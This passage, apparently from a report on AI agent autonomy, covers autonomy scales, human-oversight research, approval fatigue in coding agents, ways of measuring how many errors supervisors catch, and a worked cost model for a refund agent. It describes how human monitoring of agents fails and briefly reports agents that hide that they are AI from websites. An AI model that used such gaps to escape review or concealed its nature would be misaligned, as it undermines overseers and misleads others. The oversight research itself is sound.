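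The scale also has no level for an agent that acts unless somebody objects. Suppose the refund agent announced each payment and sent it an hour later unless an employee cancelled it. Staff wouldn't have to approve anything, so this isn't level 4, but they could block a single payment, which level 5 rules out. The OECD's four-grade scale, which Lassiter and Bent reprint, covers this case with its "human-on-the-loop" grade, for a system that acts on its own unless a person steps in to stop it.

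Each of the five levels combines a planner, a stopping rule and a set of controls, but developers can mix these differently. For example, if the shop let employees correct the amount of a refund before approving it, employees could change the agent's work as a collaborator can, but the agent would ask them only the questions it would ask an approver.

### Roles that capability makes possible

An earlier scale tied autonomy more closely to capability. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, by ranking performance as emerging, competent, expert, exceptional or superhuman. "Competent" AI does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" AI reaches the top 10%, and "exceptional" AI reaches the top 1%.

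They paired these ranks with six levels of autonomy, each named after the AI's role. For each level, they predicted how capable AI would have to be for people to use it successfully in that role. "Narrow" AI in the table works on a limited set of tasks.

| Level | AI's role | Example from 2023 | AI likely to make it work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Typing in a text editor | None |
| 1 | Tool | Grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
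| 2 | Consultant | Summarising documents on request | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI |
| 3 | Collaborator | Chess training partner | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI |
| 4 | Expert | Using AI to advance research on protein folding | Expert AGI |
| 5 | Agent | Autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues describe rising capability as "unlocking" further roles. In 2023, they listed the autonomous personal assistant as "not yet unlocked".

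The two accounts agree that a highly capable system can have a small role. Morris and colleagues write that capability makes ways of working with AI possible but doesn't determine which one people choose. They give reasons for using no AI at all, including education, enjoyment and safety. For example, a learner driver might need a car without automation even after fully self-driving cars become common. Feng and colleagues are therefore a bit unfair to cite this paper as suggesting that powerful AI makes effective agents only at the higher levels.

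The two papers differ on whether a weak system can have a high level of autonomy. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a simple agent that pays refunds under £5 and never consults anyone could be at level 5. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to require exceptional AGI or better. This is partly because they define full autonomy differently. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI knows when to consult people, whereas an agent at Feng and colleagues' level 5 has no way to consult them.

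Companies already sell agents that run without their users, even though exceptional AGI doesn't exist yet. Staufer, Feng and colleagues found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) that, by the end of 2025, some browser agents gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had begun. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that developers can choose a high level of autonomy whether or not the AI is good enough for it. It doesn't refute Morris and colleagues, who were predicting which roles would succeed in practice.

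### Grading products

Feng and colleagues gave examples for each level based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025. They placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. Their level 5 examples, Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, were research systems.

In the Index, Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Feng is a co-author, so the Index isn't an outside test of the scale. Seven annotators filled in 45 fields for each product, including one for its level of autonomy. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and didn't test how the agents behaved. A second annotator reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

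| Kind of product | Number | Usual levels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | ChatGPT Agent, 2 to 4 |
| Browser agent | 5 | 4 to 5 | Perplexity's Comet, 4 to 5 |
| Business platform, while a customer designs an agent | 13 | 1 to 2 | HubSpot's Breeze, 1 to 3 |
| The same platforms, once the agent is running | 13 | 3 to 5 | HubSpot's Breeze, 5 |

The results for business platforms are the most useful. An employee may spend an afternoon setting up an agent step by step, at level 1 or 2. Afterwards, a new email or a database change can trigger the agent with nobody present. A buyer who tried only the setup screen would overestimate how much supervision the finished agent receives.

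The ranges for whole categories are rough. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code both reach level 4, above the usual range for chat products. The Index also included only agents that could reach at least level 2, so it can't show how common each level is among AI products in general.

Feng and colleagues treat an emergency off-switch as essential at level 5, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, including HubSpot's Breeze, even though those four can run on their own. This casts doubt on some of the level 5 grades. The agents may have off-switches that public documents don't mention, but if they have none, they lack the one control that level 5 is supposed to leave the user.

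### Whether raters agree

An autonomy grade is of limited use if two careful people would assign different ones. Staufer and colleagues report discrepancies in 37 of their 1,350 entries, or under 3%, which they settled by discussion. The rate for autonomy grades could be much higher, because only 30 entries are autonomy grades and the reviewers could have disputed all of them without exceeding the total of 37. The other entries cover things such as a product's price or the company's legal name. Reviewing someone else's grade is also easier than assigning one from scratch, and a grade such as "1 to 4" leaves little room for disagreement.

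Cihon and colleagues did measure agreement, but on a different scale. Three researchers inspected the code of ten applications and scored each as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Their agreement was 0.64 on the kappa statistic, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.65 on how the application keeps people involved, the attribute closest to a user role, but only 0.30 on which actions the application can take, partly because developers can add their own tools in ways that complicate the review.

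Choudhuri and colleagues used written rules to place the developers' answers on a five-level scale adapted from one by Endsley and Kiris. They applied the rules in a fixed order until one matched. For example, they put an answer at level 1 if the developer refused all AI for a task, and at level 4 if the developer let AI act by default but kept a veto. Clear rules probably make grades more consistent, but a sentence about what someone wants is much easier to classify than a working product.

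None of this shows whether independent raters would agree on Feng and colleagues' five roles. A shop that needs consistent grades could borrow the idea of ordered rules and have two people apply them separately:

1. If the user can only read logs or switch the agent off once it is running, it is at level 5.
2. If the user does the planning, it is at level 1.
3. If the user can edit the agent's work and take over, it is at level 2.
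4. If the agent asks for advice or preferences, it is at level 3. Otherwise, it is at level 4.

Rules like these would make raters agree more often without making the grade more informative. If employees could correct the refund agent's sums and take over its cases, rule 3 would put it at level 2, even if it only ever asked them yes-or-no questions.

### Products with several settings

The Index lists Claude Code at levels 1 to 4. In planning mode, it works much like a chatbot, but when users turn on automatic approval, it can take many steps without them. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that most agents cover a range of levels, and warn that people using a chat window may not expect a request to set off consequential actions on the web.

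A range of levels is accurate for a product but doesn't help someone who has to supervise it. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that would attach the level to a particular combination of model, tools and environment. SAE similarly grades a car's features separately. This works as long as the certificate also fixes the settings that users can change, since switching on automatic approval can raise the level without changing the model or tools.

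### When the user is another agent

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialist medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. Feng and colleagues included AI users so that the scale could describe systems made of many agents. They expect a system of only level 1 agents to stall while each waits for instructions, and a system of only level 5 agents to be hard to steer.

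The drawback is that a level 4 agent may have no human approver. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), a guide for software engineers, describes a feature of OpenAI's Codex that passes certain approvals to a separate reviewing agent. If the shop did this with refunds, the refund agent would stay at level 4 even though no employee saw any payment. It would still depend on its user, the reviewing agent, but the two agents together would be working without people. A grade based on user roles should therefore specify whether the user is a person.

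### People outside the scale

Another problem is that, under this definition, the customer could count as the refund agent's user, because each refund starts with a customer's message. Customers can't direct the agent, approve its decisions or switch it off, so from their side it has even more independence than level 5 describes. The employee is the more sensible choice for grading supervision, but then the scale leaves out the customer, who loses money if the agent wrongly refuses a refund.

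The same applies to people who receive an agent's emails or run the websites it visits. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six identified themselves to websites as ordinary browsers, while ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from. Two agents that give the user the same role could differ completely in what they disclose to others. Feng and colleagues don't address this, because their definition of autonomy concerns only the user's involvement.

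### One person, many agents

Osmani argues that debates about autonomy confuse how much a person lets one agent do alone with how well that person coordinates many, and proposes a separate axis for each. The coordination axis runs from one agent on one job, through several agents working in isolation, to a coordinating agent that hands out work continuously and calls on a person only when something fails. His argument draws on how engineers use current tools rather than on data, but simple arithmetic supports it. If one level 4 agent asks for approval six times an hour, its user has ten minutes per request. With ten such agents, the user has one minute per request, although every agent is still at level 4.

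Feng and colleagues' broad definition of the user offers a partial answer, because it allows a separate grade for each working relationship. An engineer might be the approver for a coordinating agent, which is itself a collaborator with 20 coding agents. Grading both relationships describes the arrangement much better than a single level would. The two grades still leave out the number of agents and the number of requests that reach the engineer, which anyone planning the engineer's workload would also need.

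## Testing whether human supervision works

People have a task at almost every level of autonomy. Someone who approves an agent's actions has to read each request before agreeing to it, the person in a level 3 car has to take the wheel within seconds when prompted, and anyone with an off-switch has to notice when to use it. Assigning these tasks doesn't show that people can do them for hours alongside a machine that is usually right. Researchers studied this problem in control rooms and cockpits long before anyone built AI agents.

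### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable try to replace them with automation, but leave them the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. These tasks are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

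Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and the process swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has only been watching a machine may become an inexperienced one. People also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

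Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later generations wouldn't have. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time.

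Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Some monitoring may be impossible even for a fully alert person. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the human operators have no good way to judge which of those decisions to accept.

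Bainbridge's remedies included letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, training them on simulators, and designing automatic systems so that their failures are obvious. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

The paper's argument draws on other people's experiments, and many of its examples involve machinery that needs an immediate response. The shop's refund agent avoids some of these problems because an employee can take an hour to read up on a difficult request, and pausing payments does little harm. Loss of skill is still a problem, though. An employee hired after the agent arrived may never have worked out a refund from the returns policy, but has to notice when the agent misapplies it. The shop could have each employee handle 20 requests a week from scratch, with the agent's proposal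 hidden until they finish.

### The trade-off in 18 experiments

If Bainbridge was right, more automation should improve results while the machine works and make them worse when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch led a 2014 meta-analysis that studied the effect by pooling 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

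The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated. They then ranked the same conditions by their results, treating two conditions as tied unless the original study had found a statistically significant difference between them. Using ranks let them include more studies, because few reported how large their effects were.

To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Without ties, it is

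$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where *C* is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. It runs from +1, when the rankings agree completely, to −1, when one reverses the other. With three conditions there are three pairs. If two agree and one disagrees, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The meta-analysis averaged tau across the studies that had measured each outcome.

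| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.509 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 |

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what the system and its surroundings are doing and will do next. More automation was generally associated with better routine performance, but also with less situation awareness and worse manual performance once the automation stopped. The correlations measure how consistently results rose or fell with the level of automation, so −.337 doesn't mean people did 34% worse.

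The routine benefit is the best supported of these results. Awareness fell with more automation in five studies, showed no relation to it in four and rose in two. The workload figure is borderline.

The most useful finding for designers comes from six of the experiments, which compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped select an action. Helping to select an action was correlated with better routine performance (+.68) but worse performance after a failure (−.90). The researchers suggest that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, so they are much more vulnerable to a failure once a machine chooses for them. But they looked for this difference after seeing the main results, and not all six experiments measured both kinds of performance, so the −.90 strongly suggests an effect, though it is not a reliable estimate of its size.

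The meta-analysis also found no level below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks, which undercuts the simple advice that a medium level is best. It recommended keeping people involved in selecting and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work would be a serious problem.

The refund agent selects the action, so it is on the riskier side of the boundary. A version that showed staff the order, the message and the relevant policy but let them decide the amount would be on the other side. How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. The −.337 figure applies when people resume a task by hand, as the shop's staff would if the agent went down. Approving an incorrect proposal to refund £38 is a different failure, in which the agent keeps running and the employee follows its bad advice. The meta-analysis counted such errors as signs of poor situation awareness.

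### Whether the pattern holds in real work

Jamieson and Skraaning had already criticised the 18 experiments for relying on students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported a test in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure didn't appear.

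Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment wasn't a proper test of the lumberjack effect. The automation was a computerised assistant that helped crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. During the experiment, a valve in the plant wouldn't close, but the assistant kept working and might well have helped people deal with the fault. A proper test would have required the assistant itself to stop or suggest a wrong step.

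Wickens and colleagues also objected to how the study measured situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators how important readings were, not what they currently showed. A well-trained operator might know their importance without looking at the panel. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure, and with eight crews in each condition, it might have missed a real difference. The crews' ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed this too quickly.

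The objection about the valve is the strongest, because it means the experiment tested a different question. The operators' ratings are weaker evidence, since people are often poor judges of their own attention. But the reply doesn't show that the effect occurs in real control rooms either, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this is still an open question. Laboratory studies support the trade-off fairly well, but its size among trained professionals is unknown.

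Both kinds of failure can happen at the shop. If the courier's tracking system goes down, a working agent may help staff sort out the affected orders. If the agent itself misreads the returns policy, nothing in the nuclear study suggests that staff would notice.

### How people supervise agents in practice

AI companies now hold far more records of human supervision than any laboratory could collect. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from two sources. Its coding agent, Claude Code, provided complete sessions. Its public API, which other companies use to build on its models, covered a much wider range of uses but showed only isolated actions. A Claude model classified the data so that researchers did not have to read users' conversations.

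The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns grew to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

The most experienced users switched on full automatic approval about twice as often as newer ones, but experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. On the API, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

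Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. The company concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action.

Users clearly changed their behavior, but the data don't show whether they supervised well. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing context or corrections. Other interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes: 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder work. Most importantly, the study didn't count the errors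 that users missed, so a user who watches closely and one who has stopped paying attention could look the same in the records.

Anthropic acknowledges several other limits. All the data come from one provider, and about half of the API actions were in software engineering, where people can run code to see whether it works. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% are upper bounds. Claude Code also required approval by default, which pushed new users towards the habits the study found.

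Claude Code also limited its own independence by asking for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This is encouraging, although nobody checked whether it asked at the right moments.

### The gap between ability and use

Anthropic believes that its models can handle more autonomy than users grant them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence compares the length of turns in Claude Code with METR's time horizons. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, while the 99.9th percentile of turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that a time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not the time the model spends on it. The comparison therefore doesn't establish a gap.

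Anthropic's internal records are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees had evidently been intervening more than they later needed to, though the models also improved. These employees build the product and know its weaknesses, so other users might not get the same results.

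Even if there is a real gap between what models can do and what users let them do, it may be sensible. When a model fails half the time on five-hour tasks, a user who stops it every few minutes may be preventing serious mistakes. To show that this caution is excessive, a study would have to count what goes wrong when users loosen their control.

People have since delegated more to agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines use of OpenAI's Codex, providing a useful check from a second provider. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI also reports that by June its heaviest internal users, at the 99th percentile, regularly generated over 60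 hours of agent work a day, which is more than one person could watch.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses a software vendor's data on Claude Code from spring 2026. It puts the 99.9th percentile of turn duration at about 94 minutes. In 83% of the longest turns, the user was active for no more than 30% of the time. But agents were idle for some of that time, and one ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. Turn length is therefore a poor measure of how much unsupervised work an agent does.

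Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that, on average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly found that software developers begin supervising while they configure the agent and plan the work. A record of approvals and interruptions doesn't include this earlier supervision.

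How much autonomy an agent gets also depends heavily on who is using it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy they reported granting, while differences between kinds of work, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. The researchers had planned to ask about Feng and colleagues' five roles, but switched to a plain five-point scale because people in the pilot found questions about the roles hard to interpret and slow to answer. If experienced users struggle to say which role they have, a label such as "approver" may not tell them what they should be doing.

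### What supervisors miss

The most direct test of human approval is an experiment Anthropic describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

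Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. However, the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that people push back more on decisions about what to do than on single commands.

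The company also tested an automated check on the same dangerous commands, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. In August 2026, Anthropic made this check the default on its individual and team plans, in place of the user's approval. The February figures on automatic approval predate this change.

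Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because users get more work out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so 13.6% may understate how often a real user would catch such a command. The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the steep fall within sessions, since every tester worked in the same one.

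Independent research also found that people miss many defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The instructions warned that the supplied checks covered only basic functions, and in two tasks the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that those checks didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Their confidence didn't indicate whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

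Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code, so slower checking might not have caught the remaining defects. The share of defects resolved rose with Python skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The skill results fit Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need to be good at the work itself.

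*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* provides similar evidence. Among sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found clear evidence of eventual success in 4% of those with apparent novices at the task and 15% of those with apparent experts. A model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so how it read them may partly explain the link.

Feedback may help people resolve silent defects. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may account for some of the increase. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included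 only six people, so the exact difference is unreliable.

Better displays may help less than designers hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of an agent that uses a computer. Participants who saw the usual long list of steps missed small errors with large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. If the shop shows staff the customer's message next to the order, it should check whether they catch more wrong refunds or only approve refunds faster.

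Wu and colleagues found that developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always look closely at the actions they approve. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which isn't a significant difference. An action such as reading a password file can do harm without leaving a trace in the code, so careful code review won't catch it.

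Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to report scrutinizing actions less, and they didn't report using safeguards more. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The survey relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, but it gives little reason to expect that people who delegate more work will compensate by supervising more closely.

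### The refund agent's review load

The shop can estimate how well its supervision works. In the invented test described earlier, the agent got 9% of refunds wrong when it worked alone, and staff who could only approve or reject caught a third of those errors. Suppose the developers have since cut the agent's error rate to 3% and trained staff to catch 60% of the errors they see. Each check takes 45 seconds.

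Let *N* be the number of requests a day, *w* the share the agent gets wrong, *r* the number that staff review and *c* the share of errors they catch. If errors are spread evenly, the number of wrong decisions that get through is

$$E = w(N - rc)$$

The shop could review every request or only the 200 for £50 or more.

| | All 1,000 requests | Only the 200 large ones |
|---|---|---|
| Review time a day | 12.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
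| Large errors that get through | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Small errors that get through | 9.6 | 24 |
| Total | 12 | 26.4 |

Reviewing only the large requests lets through about 26 errors instead of 12, but nearly all of them are small. Reviewing the 800 small requests takes ten hours and catches about 14 errors, or roughly one every 42 minutes.

Reviewing only large refunds looks better if they are harder to get right. For example, if the agent gets 7% of the large requests and 2% of the small ones wrong, it still makes 30 errors a day. Reviewing everything would still let through 12 errors, but reviewing only the large requests would let through about 22 instead of 26.

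The table also assumes that staff are as careful on their thousandth check as on their first, which is doubtful given how quickly Anthropic's testers lost attention. With 3% of proposals wrong, someone reviewing continuously would see an error about once every 25 minutes. They would have more to look at than the nearly blank display used in the vigilance experiments, but 25 minutes between errors is long enough for approving to become a habit.

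Suppose staff who review every request catch only 30% of errors, while those who review only the large requests still catch 60% of the errors in them. Reviewing everything would still let through fewer errors a day in total (21 rather than 26). But it would let through more errors in large requests (4.2 rather than 2.4), where a mistake does the most harm.

The shorter list lets through fewer errors in total only if the catch rate under full review falls below 12%, because 12% of 1,000 requests equals 60% of 200. Anthropic's testers averaged 13.6% and dropped to about 5% in long sessions. The shop's staff may do much better with refunds than the testers did with shell commands, but those results make a rate below 12% believable.

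*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by simulating a reviewer who tires. In the simulations, sending the reviewer every action was less safe than sending a smaller share, because each extra request used up attention that a more dangerous action might need. This shows that the effect is possible, but not where it would begin for any real team.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than people can review their work. It warns that saturation can begin long before anything visibly fails. The shop might see only that staff were clearing the queue on time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce.

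Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which two systems differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At the shop's volume and speed, a difference that size would mean 96 more checks and 72 more minutes a day. A buyer comparing two agents should therefore ask how much review each needs, as well as how often it is right.

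### Measuring the catch rate

These estimates depend on the share of errors that staff catch, which few organisations know. They can't work it out from approval records alone, because a team that approves 97% of proposals may be supervising a very good agent or failing to read the proposals.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the supervisor catches. The shop could add two false proposals a day to the queue and program the payment system to block any that staff approve. If staff caught 30 of the 50 planted over 25 working days, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Narrowing that to five points would take about 370 planted errors, so a small shop would have to accept a rough estimate.

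The kind of errors planted matters as much as the number. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent defects that people resolved ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. If the shop planted only obvious mistakes, such as a £400 refund on a £40 order, the test would make supervision look better than it is. The shop should copy the kinds of mistake the agent makes, including subtle ones such as applying last year's returns policy.

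Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. The shop can reduce this risk by telling staff that it plants errors and revealing each one afterwards. But staff who know about the planted errors may be more careful than usual, so the measured rate could be slightly too high.

Between tests, managers can watch for signs of trouble that are easier to collect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether people disagree with the agent less often as they tire. If the shop's average check fell from 45 seconds to 15 on the same kind of requests, the manager would have good reason to test the team again. The paper also suggests rotating people between tasks and splitting long reviews into shifts. The shop's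 12.5 hours of daily checking is already too much for one person. Two people who each alternated an hour of reviewing with an hour of other work would need more than 12 hours to finish it, so the shop would have to assign more reviewers or send fewer requests for review.

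## Deciding how much autonomy to permit, and when to change it

An organisation that knows how often its agent makes mistakes, and how many of them its staff catch, still has to decide what the agent may do alone. It also has to revisit that decision when the agent, its tools or the people around it change. Methods for making these decisions are new, and nearly all the evidence about them comes from organisations that devised or adopted them.

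### Capability as a ceiling

At ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues grade each system twice, from C1 to C5 for what it can do and from A1 to A5 for what the company allows it to do.

| Level | What the system can do (C) | What it may do (A) | What people do at that permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or reason simply when called | A single task, when a person calls it | Carry out the work, with the agent as a tool |
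| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Give advice | Take every action themselves |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and finish tasks that people define | Carry out a workflow under supervision | Watch, approve or reverse its actions |
| 4 | Plan and finish open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor itself and adapt | Make and carry out decisions within a policy | Set the policy |

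Assessors first grade a system's capability, which limits how much autonomy it can be given, so a C3 system can't go above A3. They then use the company's existing risk questionnaires to judge whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they move down a level and judge again. If the risk is still too high at A1, the company doesn't deploy the system, and its developers have to redesign it. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to end up between A1 and A3.

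The ceiling depends on what kinds of thing a system can do and very little on how often it gets them right. A C4 agent that gets a tenth of its work wrong has the same ceiling as one that almost never fails, so the questionnaires have to provide most of the safeguards against unreliable systems. The ceiling can also be low for simple systems that are safe. A script that refunds cancelled orders overnight does no planning, so it would probably count as C1 and could run only when a person called it, even though shops have safely run scripts like that for years.

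A3 is also broader than its place in the middle of the scale suggests. An A3 agent may act with a person's approval, or without it if someone can reverse the action or the company can limit the damage in some other way. Two A3 agents could therefore leave very different amounts of work to their supervisors.

### Two systems at ExxonMobil

The first of the company's two examples is a system that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent passes the work to one agent that locates the gap, another that reads the logs to find the cause and a third that starts a repair job. Each of these agents is C3 by itself, but Zheng and colleagues grade the whole system C4 because the agents together break a goal into steps and carry it out.

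They run it at A3. An unsupervised repair job can corrupt other systems that use the same data, so a person monitors the results and approves the consequential repairs. They regard A2, where the system would only recommend repairs, as a workable alternative, but they chose A3 because people can compare the repaired data with an independent record and undo a repair that went wrong.

The second system advises engineers in oil and gas fields, who have about 20,000 free-text reports to review each year. It searches the reports, reads equipment drawings and calculates what size of equipment a well needs. It sends each question to a single specialist agent along a set route, which makes it C3, and the company allows it only to advise, at A2. Nobody can check its conclusions against an outside record, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. Interpreting the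 reports also takes experience that isn't written down. The system has automatic checks on its steps, but engineers can't use them to determine whether it did the right calculation for the problem.

The data repairs are both reversible and independently checkable, and the equipment advice is neither, so the examples don't show what to do with an action that has only one of these properties. Checking probably matters more, because people can undo a mistake only after they notice it. Zheng and colleagues warn that a bad repair job can silently lower the quality of the data. Such a repair is reversible in principle, but it may stay in place for months because nobody notices it.

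All of this evidence comes from the company itself. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the two deployments demonstrate the framework's effectiveness, but they report only the reasoning behind each level. They don't count failures or compare the deployments with systems that the company approved in another way. They also want different reviewers to give similar systems the same grade, but they leave testing this to future work. Both deployments ended up one level below the ceiling, and another team using the same questionnaires might have stopped one level higher or lower.

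### A permit for the refund agent

The shop's refund agent uses tools to finish a task that people have defined, but it doesn't plan open-ended work. That makes it C3, with a ceiling of A3. The managers' rule, which lets it pay refunds under £50 without approval, is possible at A3 only if the shop can reverse a payment or limit the damage. Staff can easily check a refund against the order and the returns policy, but once the money has reached a customer's card, getting £38 back would cost more than it is worth. The shop could solve this by holding each unapproved payment for an hour so staff can cancel it, and by capping the daily total.

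The next question is whether the risk is acceptable. In the earlier estimate, the agent got 3% of refunds wrong, staff caught 60% of the errors they saw, and checking all 800 small requests took ten hours a day. Suppose an hour of staff time costs £15 and a wrong small refund costs £20 on average, including losses to customers wrongly refused a refund. Checking then costs £150 a day and prevents about 14 errors that would have cost £288, so the managers gave their permission too early.

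The same figures show when permission would make sense. Let *K* be the daily cost of checking, *N* the number of requests checked, *c* the share of errors that staff catch and *L* the loss from each error. Checking stops paying for itself when the agent's error rate falls below

$$w^* = \frac{K}{NcL} = \frac{150}{800 \times 0.6 \times 20} \approx 1.6\%.$$

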